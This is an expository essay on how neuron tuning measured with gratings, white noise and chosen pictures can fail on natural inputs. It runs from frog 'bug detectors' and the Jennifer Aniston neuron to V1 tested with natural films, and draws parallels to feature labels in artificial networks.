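# Neural tuning measured on artificial stimuli and its failures on natural inputs

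## Tuning, receptive fields and the stimuli used to measure them

A sensory neuron fires spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all about the same size. What changes with the stimulus is how many spikes it fires and when. Neuroscientists therefore describe such a neuron by what makes it fire: one cell in visual cortex fires for near-vertical edges, another in auditory cortex for tones around 4 kHz. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of artificial neural networks, describe the parts of a network in the same way, by the text or images that drive them. (*Unit* is a convenient word for either kind of part.)

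Both descriptions are based on a finite set of inputs that the experimenter chose, and they may not hold for other inputs. A neuron's responses to striped patterns on a screen, for example, may not predict how it responds to a film of a forest.

### Tuning curves and receptive fields

The simplest measurement varies one property of the stimulus. An experimenter shows a grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes) at a dozen orientations, several times each, and counts the neuron's spikes in a fixed time window after each showing. The average count plotted against orientation is the neuron's tuning curve. Its peak marks the preferred orientation, and its width shows how selective the neuron is. The experimenter holds contrast, stripe width and everything around the grating fixed, so the curve doesn't show how the response depends on them. For an auditory neuron, the experimenter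 does the same with pure tones of different frequencies.

No experiment can test a neuron with every possible stimulus. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* (Li, 2025) calculates that a screen of 10 by 10 pixels with ten grey levels can show 10^100 different images, which is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Every description of a neuron therefore rests on a tiny fraction of the possible stimuli and relies on a model to predict responses to the rest.

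The usual model starts from the receptive field, the part of the stimulus space that changes the neuron's response. In practice this is a filter, a set of weights with one for each pixel at each moment of the recent past. The model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by its weight and adds up the results (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*). Light raises the response where the weights are positive (an ON region), and darkness raises it where they are negative (an OFF region). Images that resemble the filter give a large sum. Many cells in the retina have a round centre with a surround of opposite sign, while the simple cells of primary visual cortex (V1) have elongated regions, which make them selective for orientation. For auditory neurons, the weights cover sound frequency and recent time, and together they form a spectrotemporal receptive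 field (STRF).

A filter determines a tuning curve. For example, as a grating rotates over an elongated filter, the sum peaks when the stripes line up with the filter. But an orientation curve isn't enough to identify the filter, because many different filters would produce the same curve.

### The linear-nonlinear model

A weighted sum can be negative and a firing rate can't. Nor can a rate rise without limit, because a neuron needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike. The linear-nonlinear model deals with both problems by passing the sum through a curve:

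$$\hat r(t) = f\big(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{s}(t)\big) = f\big(k_1 s_1(t) + k_2 s_2(t) + \dots + k_D s_D(t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}(t)$ is the stimulus over a short window ending at time $t$, represented as a list of $D$ numbers. The filter $\mathbf{k}$ holds one weight for each number. The dot product $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{s}(t)$ is a single number, which Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, calls the generator signal. The fixed curve $f$ turns the generator signal into the predicted firing rate $\hat r(t)$, and is typically flat near zero for weak inputs and rises after that. Many versions then generate spikes at random at that rate.

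In Chichilnisky's example, a display with 256 pixels and three colours is shown to a neuron whose response depends on the last 15 frames, so each stimulus consists of 11,520 numbers. The model assumes that these numbers affect the neuron's average rate only through a single sum, so two stimuli with the same sum must produce the same average rate, however different they look. This assumption lets an experimenter fit the model from about an hour of recording, but it is also the part of the model most likely to fail.

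To find the filter, the experimenter shows a rapid random stimulus, keeps the stretch that came just before each spike, and averages these stretches. The result is the spike-triggered average:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,\mathbf{s}(t)}{\sum_t n_t}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of spikes in time bin $t$. Chichilnisky proves that under certain conditions $\mathbf{a}$ points in the same direction as $\mathbf{k}$. The argument is short and worth following, because it shows exactly what the method needs.

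Let the stimulus be Gaussian white noise: every pixel in every frame is an independent draw from the same bell curve, measured as a deviation from mean grey. Picture each stimulus as a point in a space of $D$ dimensions. The cloud of points is then equally dense in all directions. Take any stimulus $\mathbf{s}$ and reflect it across the line along $\mathbf{k}$. The mirror image $\mathbf{s}^*$ is just as probable, and it has the same product with $\mathbf{k}$, so the model assigns it the same average response. Add the two together and their sideways parts cancel, which leaves something that lies along $\mathbf{k}$. All stimuli pair off like this, so the whole average lies along $\mathbf{k}$ too, almost regardless of the shape of $f$. (The exception is a curve that treats positive and negative sums alike. The average is then zero.)

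Once the filter is known, it is easy to estimate $f$ by computing the generator signal for every time bin, grouping bins with similar values, and averaging the spike counts in each group. Chichilnisky applied the procedure to ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, from macaque monkeys. For one cell, the average stimulus before a spike showed a bright spot with a weak dark surround. Going back in time from the spike, this pattern faded to grey at about 200 milliseconds. The average stimulus therefore shows both the cell's receptive field and the length of its memory.

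The proof requires the stimulus distribution to be symmetric. If neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, a pixel that doesn't influence the neuron will still show up in the average when its neighbour does influence it. The standard correction multiplies the average by the inverse of the stimulus correlation matrix, which amounts to ordinary linear regression. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, explain that this correction is valid only if the distribution is a stretched version of a symmetric one, as it is for correlated Gaussian noise. Photographs and speech don't meet that condition.

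### Why gratings, white noise and pure tones became standard

A grating has a handful of parameters, such as orientation, stripe width, contrast and speed, and a pure tone has fewer. An experimenter can hold all but one fixed and attribute any change in firing to the parameter that changed. Another laboratory can regenerate the same stimulus from a one-line description in a methods section. *Stimulus dependent transformations between synaptic and spiking receptive fields in auditory cortex* likewise recommends synthetic sounds for hearing research because they are under full experimental control.

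Researchers who thought visual neurons were linear had another reason to use gratings. A linear system only rescales and delays a sine wave, and any image is a sum of sine-wave gratings, so a linear neuron's responses to gratings would determine its response to every possible image. Carandini and colleagues recall that the linear receptive field was the standard model of early vision until the 1990s, partly because it was so tractable.

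The symmetry proof supports the use of white noise, and Chichilnisky lists some practical advantages as well. White noise covers a wide range of inputs and mixes them so quickly that slow drifts in a cell's responsiveness have little effect on the measurement. It avoids strong or prolonged stimulation, to which neurons adapt, and it suits recordings from many neurons at once.

The approach works well on stimuli like those used to fit the model. In an example from Carandini and colleagues, a linear-nonlinear model fitted to a guinea pig ganglion cell's responses to 100 seconds of flickering white noise accounted for 81% of the variance in its response to new flicker with the same average brightness and contrast. They warn that performance would fall off quickly after a change in almost any aspect of the stimulus. At higher contrast, for instance, the best filter is weaker and briefer, so the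 model needs a new filter.

### What is different about natural images and sounds

White noise has equal power at all frequencies. Li notes that in natural images, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is now spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter, so most of the variation in a natural image comes from broad patches of light and shade, with little from fine detail.

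The same fact implies that neighbouring pixels are correlated, so they mostly have similar brightness. But natural images also contain correlations that no power spectrum can express. Gaussian noise with the same spectrum as a photograph looks like clouds and has no edges. Edges exist because parts of an image line up across many pixels at once, and a measure that compares pixels two at a time can't detect that alignment.

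Individual values also have an unusual distribution. It is skewed, because in most scenes the majority of points are darker than the average and a few are far brighter, and it has heavy tails. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, measured the sound pressure in recordings of English and Russian prose and found long, nearly exponential tails, qualitatively like those of light intensity in natural scenes. A Gaussian signal is more than five standard deviations from its mean about once in 1.7 million samples, while a signal with symmetric exponential tails is that far out about once in 1,200. A natural stimulus therefore repeatedly drives a neuron into ranges that white noise almost never reaches.

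These are all properties of the stimulus ensemble, which is the set of inputs used in a measurement and how often each occurs. A fitted filter depends on both the neuron and the ensemble.

Some findings from artificial stimuli may still hold for natural inputs. Li recorded 3,414 neurons in the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain area with direct input from the retina, and grouped them by their responses to four natural films. The 16 groups matched functional types from earlier work with artificial stimuli fairly well. In 11 of the groups, five types supplied more than half of the neurons. Li takes this as a sign that the representation is largely independent of the kind of stimulus. That may be too strong, because knowing which cells belong together is much less than being able to predict what any of them will do during a film, and some of the grouping came simply from which part of the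 screen a cell responded to.

### Explainable variance

A test of prediction needs a fair score. Show a neuron the same film twice and it will fire somewhat differently each time, and no model that has only the film to go on can predict the difference. Meyer and colleagues, following earlier work by Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, split the response on the $n$-th showing into a repeatable part and noise:

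$$r^{(n)}(t) = \mu(t) + \eta^{(n)}(t)$$

The explainable variance is the variance of $\mu(t)$ over time. Nobody can observe $\mu(t)$ directly, but repeats make it possible to estimate its variance, because averaging over $N$ showings leaves the repeatable part alone and divides the noise variance by $N$. If $V_1$ is the typical variance of a single response and $V_N$ the variance of the average response, then

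$$\text{explainable variance} \approx \frac{N V_N - V_1}{N-1}$$

Suppose ten showings give $V_1 = 10$ and $V_{10} = 4.6$. The explainable variance is $(46 - 10)/9 = 4$, and the other 6 units are noise. A model that captures 3 units explains 30% of the variance in single responses, but 75% of the explainable variance. Without the correction, a good model of an unreliable neuron would look worse than a mediocre model of a reliable one.

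The percentage of variance a model is reported to explain depends on which corrections were applied. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, fitted a model to a macaque V1 cell and tested it on natural films. The model explained 10% of the variance in a single showing and 18% after they corrected for noise in the test responses. They extrapolated that the same type of model would explain 25% if it were fitted with unlimited data. This last figure estimates how well that type of model could perform, not how well the fitted one did. Two papers may therefore report different percentages partly because they made different corrections.

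Explainable variance also depends on the stimulus set, and there is almost none if the stimuli never vary in the feature a neuron responds to.

### Units in artificial networks

A typical unit in an artificial network also takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, so the formula above applies to it literally. But the inputs to a unit deep in the network are other units, so it is hard to tell from its weights which sentences or pictures will drive it. Researchers therefore test it much as a neuroscientist would test a neuron. They feed a large dataset through the network, record the unit's value at every word or image, and look at the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. These are the unit's maximally activating examples, and a short description of what they share ("dates", say, or "dog faces") becomes its feature label. The unit may be a single artificial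 neuron, a direction in the activity of a whole layer, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few parts. Noise is hardly an issue, since the same input normally gives the same value every time. Coverage is a bigger problem. Twenty passages out of a million are 0.002% of the data, and they all come from one end of the unit's range, so they show the peak of its tuning curve but not the rest. Another dataset would also have a different top twenty.

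### One unit, several filters

A toy example shows how an unchanged unit can yield different descriptions. Let the stimulus be a single number $x$ and the response $r = x^2$, with no noise. Now fit a straight line. For stimuli with mean zero, the least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $r$ divided by the variance of $x$:

$$b = \frac{E[x \cdot x^2]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{E[x^3]}{E[x^2]}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the ensemble. The unit appears nowhere in this expression except through its squaring. Everything else comes from the stimuli.

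| Stimulus ensemble | E[x²] | E[x³] | Slope | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally often | 1 | 0 | 0 | r = 1 |
| 2 a third of the time, otherwise −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | r = 2 + x |
| −2 a third of the time, otherwise +1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | r = 2 − x |
| −2, −1, +1 or +2, equally often | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | r = 2.5 |

When $x$ is +1 or −1, the unit looks untuned, and a more complex model would not help because the response is always 1. In the next row the slope is 1, and an experimenter would report that the unit prefers large positive values. With the mirror-image ensemble, the experimenter would report that it prefers large negative values. In the last row the response varies between 1 and 4, and all of that variance is explainable, but the line captures none of it.

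In the second row, the line fits perfectly, giving 4 at $x = 2$ and 1 at $x = -1$, as the unit does. It would also predict held-out data from the same ensemble without error, so such data can't reveal that the line is wrong for other stimuli. At $x = -2$, for example, the line gives 0 but the unit gives 4. The line's slope comes from $E[x^3]$, which measures skew for mean-zero stimuli. Natural images are strongly skewed, unlike Gaussian noise.

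### Three reasons a description may fail on new inputs

**The model has the wrong form.** This is why the line fitted to $x^2$ fails, and the same problem arises with some cells in V1. A complex cell responds to a stripe pattern of the right orientation regardless of which stripes are light and which are dark, so no single pixel consistently raises or lowers its firing. David and Gallant fitted one such cell in two ways to the same responses to natural films. A filter on pixel brightness showed no clear orientation tuning and explained 3% of the response variance, and more data would not have fixed this. A filter on the strength of each stripe pattern, ignoring the pattern's position, showed clear tuning for vertical and explained 37%.

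Fitting a model of the wrong form can also add features to the estimated receptive field that the neuron doesn't have. Meyer and colleagues simulated auditory neurons with a known filter followed by a threshold and, in some cases, a power law, then fitted linear filters to the simulated responses to speech and synthetic ripples. The fitted filters could show sensitivity to frequencies and times outside the true receptive field, because the sound there was correlated with some nonlinear function of the sound inside it.

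**Correlated stimuli can bias the estimate** even when the form of the model is correct. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a linear-nonlinear visual neuron, with one filter and a noisy threshold, responding to patches of natural photographs. They computed the spike-triggered average exactly, as if from infinite data, and applied the standard correction for correlations. The result overlapped with the true filter by 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A different method, which searches for the filter whose output carries the most information about the spikes, reached 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes with the same neuron and photographs, so the poor match was due to the first estimator.

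The same paper simulates an auditory neuron whose spike-triggered average differed between English and Russian speech and matched the true filter in neither case. The error in these simulations grows with the strength of the nonlinearity. David and Gallant pointed out that nobody had yet determined how large the bias is in practice.

A neuron's fitted filter can differ between stimulus sets because the neuron adapts, meaning that its responses shift with the stimuli it has recently received. Both filters can then be right, each for its own conditions. But a changed filter isn't enough to show adaptation, since the toy unit's fitted slope went from 1 to −1 although the unit itself didn't change. To test for adaptation, Meyer and colleagues recommend embedding the same distribution of test stimuli in two different contexts and fitting the model only to the responses to those stimuli. If the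 filters still differ, a difference in the stimuli used for fitting can't be the cause. An artificial network with frozen weights doesn't adapt in this sense, as long as everything it has read counts as part of its input. When a feature label fails on new text, the likely causes are therefore the label's form and the data used to derive it.

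## Frog "bug detectors" and grandmother cells, or naming a neuron after its best stimulus

Physiologists first mapped the frog's eye with small spots of light. Haldan Keffer Hartline used this method in the 1930s and found that some optic nerve fibres fire when a spot comes on, some when it goes off and some at both moments. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that such findings could be true but misleading. A spot has a size, an edge and a curvature as well as a brightness, and an experimenter who only switches it on and off can't tell which of these matters. They compared the method to flashing lights at a weather observer to learn the code he uses to report clouds.

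They started instead from how a frog uses its eyes. A frog hunts by sight but eats only moving food, so it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will leap at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small object that moves like an insect.

### The frog experiment

Lettvin's group laid each frog on a cork platform with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across. Small magnets held objects against the inner surface, and a larger magnet outside moved them about. The experimenters could then show discs, rectangles and other shapes, still or moving, while an electrode recorded from fibres in the optic nerve or from their endings in the tectum, the frog's main visual centre. Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2° of the visual field.)

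| Fibre class | What drives it | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that enters the field, including one that then stops | About 2° |
| Net convexity | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline, moving against its background | About 7° in one example |
| Moving edge | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | About 12° |
| Net dimming | A drop in light, most of all at the centre of the field | About 15° |

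The convexity fibres interested them most. When the field was 7° wide, a dark square 8° on a side evoked no response if it entered edge first but a good response if it entered corner first. Objects about half as wide as the field worked best, and jerky motion worked better than smooth. A pattern of dots moving as a whole evoked little response, but if one dot moved differently from the rest, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone.

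The experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object, 1° wide, across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues made a milder claim about bugs than their reputation suggests. They called the class net convexity detectors and admitted that some fibres fell between this class and the contrast detectors. In the conclusion, they wrote that they were "tempted" to call the convexity fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug. Later writers dropped this hesitation. For example, Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* cover the paper under the title "Bug Detectors".

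Lettvin and colleagues are less hedged in their general rule for naming, which says that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most and should be named after that quality. After finding the best stimulus, though, they also looked for the aspect of it that mattered, such that changing everything else had little effect. For example, they ran the photograph test and dimmed the light about 300-fold. This makes the label much safer. Still, the paper reports no comparison between a real insect and a black disc of the same size, and a disc about 3 millimetres wide already drove the fibres well. The evidence supports "small, dark, convex and moving against its background", but whether that amounts to "bug" depends on what else in a pond fits the description.

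### Two insect labels for one retina

Barlow (1953), in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, had already suggested that some retinal fibres act as fly detectors. He used spots of light to study fibres that fire both when a light turns on and when it turns off. Light in the outer part of their field counteracts light at the centre, which makes them sensitive to small things that move within the field. Lettvin's group later classed these fibres as moving-edge detectors and gave the insect label to a different class, though a passing fly would presumably drive both.

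Barlow disliked the later names. In a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina, he and two colleagues agreed with much of Lettvin's thinking but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

Later work on toads compared the label with behaviour. From the late 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert moved small black shapes in front of common toads and counted how often the toads turned to catch them. A toad turns towards a thin stripe that moves along its own length, as a worm does, but mostly ignores the same stripe when it moves at right angles to its length. The toad's retinal fibres don't distinguish these two cases as the animal does. Some neurons in the tectum distinguish them much better, and damage to a neighbouring region leaves toads snapping at almost anything that moves. The prey label therefore fits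 a circuit in the brain better than it fits a fibre from the eye, which provides only part of the information.

### Edges, hands and grandmothers

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat black dots and bright spots all over a screen, but the neuron they were recording in its visual cortex barely responded. Then it fired vigorously as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The neuron was responding to a faint line cast by the edge of the glass as it swept across the cat's retina, not to the dot on the slide, and it fired only when the line had a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel confirmed that orientation mattered by testing lines at other angles. But they had found the right family of stimuli by accident, which gave them little evidence about whether an untried family would have worked even better.

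Charles Gross and colleagues also found an effective stimulus by chance, while recording from a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway. One neuron had not responded to any pattern of light, but it fired strongly when they waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing it with paper cut-outs. No simple physical measure explained which shapes worked, but the neuron responded more strongly to shapes that looked more like the shadow of a monkey's hand, as judged by the experimenters. Twelve hours is a long time to record from one neuron, but the search still centered on a stimulus found by chance.

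The idea of a neuron for each recognisable thing is older than either experiment. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga traces it through William James's "pontifical" cells and Jerzy Konorski's "gnostic" ones. The term "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, about a neurosurgeon who removes all the neurons that respond to a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. The term has since meant a neuron that responds to one person or thing, in any view, and to nothing else.

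Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* offered a more serious version in 1972. It proposed that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of highly selective neurons, each signalling something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Barlow called the pattern that drives such a neuron its trigger feature. The last of his five "dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, equates a high firing rate with high certainty that the trigger feature is present. This claim is stronger than a label because it infers what is present from the neuron's firing, so justifying it requires knowing how often other things make the neuron fire.

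### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best candidates for grandmother cells came from people with epilepsy. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

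In a first session, patients saw about 94 pictures on average: famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, with some chosen after an interview. The researchers picked out the pictures that had driven at least one unit and came back soon afterwards with three to eight different views of each subject. They showed every picture six times, for one second each. A unit counted as responsive if a picture raised its firing more than five standard deviations above baseline, with at least two spikes. Of 993 units, 132 met this standard. (About two thirds of the 993 were "multi-units", mixtures of neurons that the electrode couldn't separate.)

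One unit in a patient's left hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, from a set of 87. It averaged 4.85 spikes for these pictures, compared with 0.02 in the moments before a picture appeared. No other picture had a significant effect.

To decide whether a unit was invariant, Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated it as a classifier. For the Aniston unit, a picture counted as "Aniston" if its spike count was above a threshold. The hit rate is the share of Aniston pictures above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of other pictures above it. Lowering the threshold traces out a curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture drives the unit more than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting half. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5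 means none. They repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of seven pictures, and called the unit invariant if the real group had a larger area than all 99. The Aniston unit had an area of 1.00. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, 38 of them for particular people, with a median area of 0.94.

This is good evidence that such units group very different pictures of one person. Eight units also responded selectively to the written name. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Opera House, which suggests that the firing depended on what the patient thought the building was.

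The score is much weaker evidence that a unit responds to nobody else. It compares Aniston with only 80 other pictures, so a unit that also fired for 200 people missing from the set would score just as well. The unit also didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, as a plain Aniston detector should, but the analysis counted those pictures among the "others", so the lack of response improved the unit's score.

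The popular label appeared immediately, in Gosline's *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'* (2005). The researchers argued against one cell per person. Some of their units responded to two people, and they had explored only a tiny part of the possible stimuli. They had also found an effective picture in about half an hour. If each cell had only one effective stimulus among 10,000 familiar things, a set of 90 pictures would include it for fewer than 1% of cells.

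### How many other things would the cell respond to?

In 2006 members of the same group put numbers on this. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, define a cell's sparseness $a$ as the fraction of all the things a person knows that would make the cell respond. Suppose that every value of $a$ is equally likely beforehand, and that the cell then responds to $s$ of $S$ things shown. Bayes' rule gives the probability density

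$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a cell that responds to 1 of 100 things, the density peaks at $a = 1\%$, and 95% of the probability lies between about 0.24% and 5.4%. Waydo and colleagues assume that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things. With 10,000, the peak corresponds to 100 things that drive the cell, and the range runs from about 24 to 540. The total would pass a thousand only near the top of the range, in a person who recognises 30,000 things.

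A cell like this can look perfectly selective. Suppose it responds to Aniston and to 100 other things out of 10,000. The probability that none of those 100 is among the 99 other pictures shown with hers is about $0.99^{99}$, or 37%.

Data from one cell allow a wide range of estimates, so Waydo and colleagues pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions in 11 patients. They estimated that a cell responds on average to 0.54% of things, or roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, a typical picture would activate some 5 million. They call the estimate an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss neurons that never fire and partly because the pictures showed things familiar to the patients.

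Their model fits less well than they suggest. At a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts 15.9 responsive units in an average session, but the real average was 7.9. The number of effective pictures was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), so about half as many units as expected were producing the responses. Differences in size between sessions may explain some of this. The same pattern would also appear if a few units responded to many things and most to hardly any, whereas the model assumes that all units are equally sparse.

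Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested that assumption on newer data and found that it fits extremely badly. A model with two groups fits the hippocampus well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. On these figures, about 86% of the cells that respond to exactly one of 100 stimuli belong to the near-silent group. A cell in that group would respond to perhaps 10 to 30 things in all, which is closer to a grandmother cell than the earlier estimate but still not one.

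*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* defends the stronger view. A true grandmother cell should be silent in almost every experiment, because its one subject is rarely among the pictures, and the fits allow for cells that respond to one thing in 4,200. Silence is compatible with both views. Magyar and Collins think a direct test on a single cell appears impossible, and the arithmetic supports them. If one other thing among 10,000 also drove the cell, an experimenter would have to show about 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Showing each for one second, six times, would take nearly 16 hours without a break.

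### Concept cells in films and stories

Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells, and recent experiments have tested them with more than isolated pictures. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,286 neurons while 29 patients watched *500 Days of Summer*. They found 45 neurons that responded when Tom, the male lead, appeared and 38 that responded to Summer, the female lead. Their test would find about 23 for each character by chance. They also found 195 neurons that responded to camera cuts.

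This doesn't refute the picture experiments, because the patients had not known these faces for long and nobody had selected the characters for already driving a neuron. The researchers chose the film because German viewers hardly knew its cast. But the result does show how much the usual screening contributes to the clean examples. Characters also tend to appear at cuts, so some of the 45 and 38 may be responses to the cut. In the published review of Gerken's *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, a reviewer remarks that a group of seemingly unresponsive neurons predicted the film's content better than the responsive ones. Labeling only the most responsive neurons could therefore miss much of the information in the region.

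Experiments that use stories still select neurons by screening them with pictures. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 17 patients first saw 100 to 150 pictures. The researchers then built a simple story for each patient from up to 12 pictures that had driven their neurons, and found that activity during later sleep reflected the story's contents but not its order. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, likewise start from the observation that human concept cells seem to respond to their subject regardless of context. Both studies test whether a neuron's label still holds in a new setting, but neither searches for other things that would drive the same cell.

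### From best stimulus to detector

The reasoning behind all these names has several steps, and an experiment can support some without the others:

1. Of the stimuli tried, X drove the unit most.
2. Nothing left untried would drive it more.
3. X drives the unit because it is X, and not because of some simpler property such as its size or outline.
4. Little else that the animal encounters drives the unit nearly as strongly.
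5. The animal's brain uses the unit's firing to recognise or respond to X.

If all five hold, it is fair to say that the unit detects X. The recording itself establishes only the first.

| Case | Evidence beyond the best stimulus | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Frog convexity fibre | Changes of shape, lighting and background | Insects against matching discs; whether the frog's leap depends on these fibres |
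| Hubel and Wiesel's first edge cell | Lines at other orientations | Patterns other than spots and lines |
| Gross's hand cell | Twelve hours of paper cut-outs | Most other objects a monkey sees; any role in recognising hands |
| Jennifer Aniston unit | Seven different pictures of her, and 80 others | Nearly everyone and everything else the patient knew |

Using a computer to design images that excite a neuron addresses the second step, because the computer searches far more widely than a person with a box of slides. It doesn't help with the fourth step, since thousands of other images can excite the neuron almost as much as the best one. A label for a language-model neuron has the same gaps when it is based on the twenty passages that activate the neuron most.

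### What knowledge of the animal can justify

A naturalist could answer part of this, because the fourth step concerns only what the animal encounters. If nearly everything in a pond that is small, dark and moving against its background is an insect, the convexity fibres needn't distinguish insects from black discs, and the frog itself doesn't distinguish them.

Invented numbers show how much the surroundings matter. Suppose a fibre fires for 90% of passing insects and for 1% of all other visual events. In a pond where one event in ten is an insect, the probability that a burst of firing signals one is

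$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 91\%$$

On a laboratory bench where one event in a thousand is an insect, the probability that an insect caused the fibre to fire falls to about 8%, although the fibre is the same. "Bug detector" can therefore be a fair description of what the fibre does for a frog in a pond but predict its behaviour in an experiment poorly. Barlow equated a neuron's firing with certainty that its stimulus is present, but that certainty also depends on how common the stimulus is.

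Knowing an animal's natural history also helps researchers find effective stimuli. Lettvin's group tried stimuli like a small dark disc moving in jerks over still grass early on because they knew what frogs eat, and a random search through patterns would have taken much longer to reach one. Ewert's work on toads shows the limits of this approach, because knowing that an animal hunts worms doesn't reveal which of its neurons separates worms from everything else. To find that out, researchers had to record at several stages and compare the responses with the animal's own choices.

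The defence works best for an animal that eats few kinds of food and has a few fixed reactions. It helps little with the Aniston unit, because nobody has a list of what a person uses the hippocampus to recognise, and the patient's surroundings contained thousands of familiar things that the researchers never showed.

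## Primary visual cortex tested with gratings, natural films and photographs

Most of what physiologists know about primary visual cortex (V1) comes from experiments with bars and gratings. Animals rarely see such patterns outside a laboratory, so natural films and photographs are a hard test of that knowledge.

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques. While a monkey stared at a fixed point, they showed one of two stimuli in a neuron's receptive field. The first was a film in which a patch of a photograph stayed in place briefly and then jumped, to imitate the eye looking around a scene. The second was a rapid sequence of gratings. They fitted the same form of model to the responses to each stimulus, then used both models to predict the neuron's response to a new film.

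On average, the film-fitted model predicted the new responses more than twice as accurately as the grating-fitted one, and it did better in over 75% of the neurons. The two models differed mostly in their inhibitory weights, which lower the predicted firing rate, and these differences accounted for the whole gap in accuracy. During films, neurons often showed stronger inhibition late in the response, and the orientations and stripe widths that inhibited them shifted in complicated ways.

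A description such as "prefers vertical edges" therefore remains fairly accurate when the stimulus changes, because it covers only what excites the neuron. But it leaves out the part of the tuning that mattered most for predicting responses to the film.

The film-fitted model had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of stimulus it was fitted to. As with the toy unit that squares its input, different weights don't prove that the neuron behaved differently, though *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* reports that some of the change is in the neuron's behavior.

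In his 2004 lecture *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen describes a similar test in anaesthetised cats. He and his colleagues measured each cell's filter with a flickering pattern much like white noise, then used it to predict responses to films that included *The Big Lebowski*. They fitted the output curve to the film responses, so only the filter came from the noise. Even so, most correlations between predicted and actual responses were well below 0.5, the level at which the model explains a quarter of the variance. The correlations in his examples range from 0.03 to 0.79. The filters predicted film responses well for a few cells but not for many others, though some of these failures are unsurprising because the model was designed for simple cells.

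### A benchmark for natural films

To test how well models fitted to films predict neurons' responses to films, David and Gallant recorded 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques and compared two models. Both models received the central part of the film, a square twice as wide as the receptive field, reduced to 18 by 18 pixels. They predicted the firing rate in 14-millisecond steps from roughly the last 200 milliseconds of film.

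The linear model is a linear-nonlinear model whose fixed curve is a threshold. It takes the weighted sum of pixel brightness, subtracts a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. With 324 pixels and 14 time steps, it needs more than 4,500 weights per neuron.

The Fourier power model adds a first step that breaks each frame into gratings of different orientations and stripe widths, squares the strength of each grating, and discards its phase (the position of its light and dark stripes). The model then applies its weights to these squared strengths instead of to pixels, and everything else stays the same.

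This helps because a complex cell's response to a grating is roughly the same at every position, and the grating's squared strength is exactly the same. The output of a linear filter that matches the grating is instead proportional to $\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is how far the grating has moved through its cycle. The output is highest when light stripes fall on the filter's positive weights, and equally far below zero when dark stripes do.

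| | Linear model | Fourier power model |
|---|---|---|
| Response variance explained, 72 neurons | 13% | 19% |
| Explainable variance, 49 neurons, corrected for limited data | 21% | 40% |
| Neurons that it predicted significantly better | 11 | 31 |

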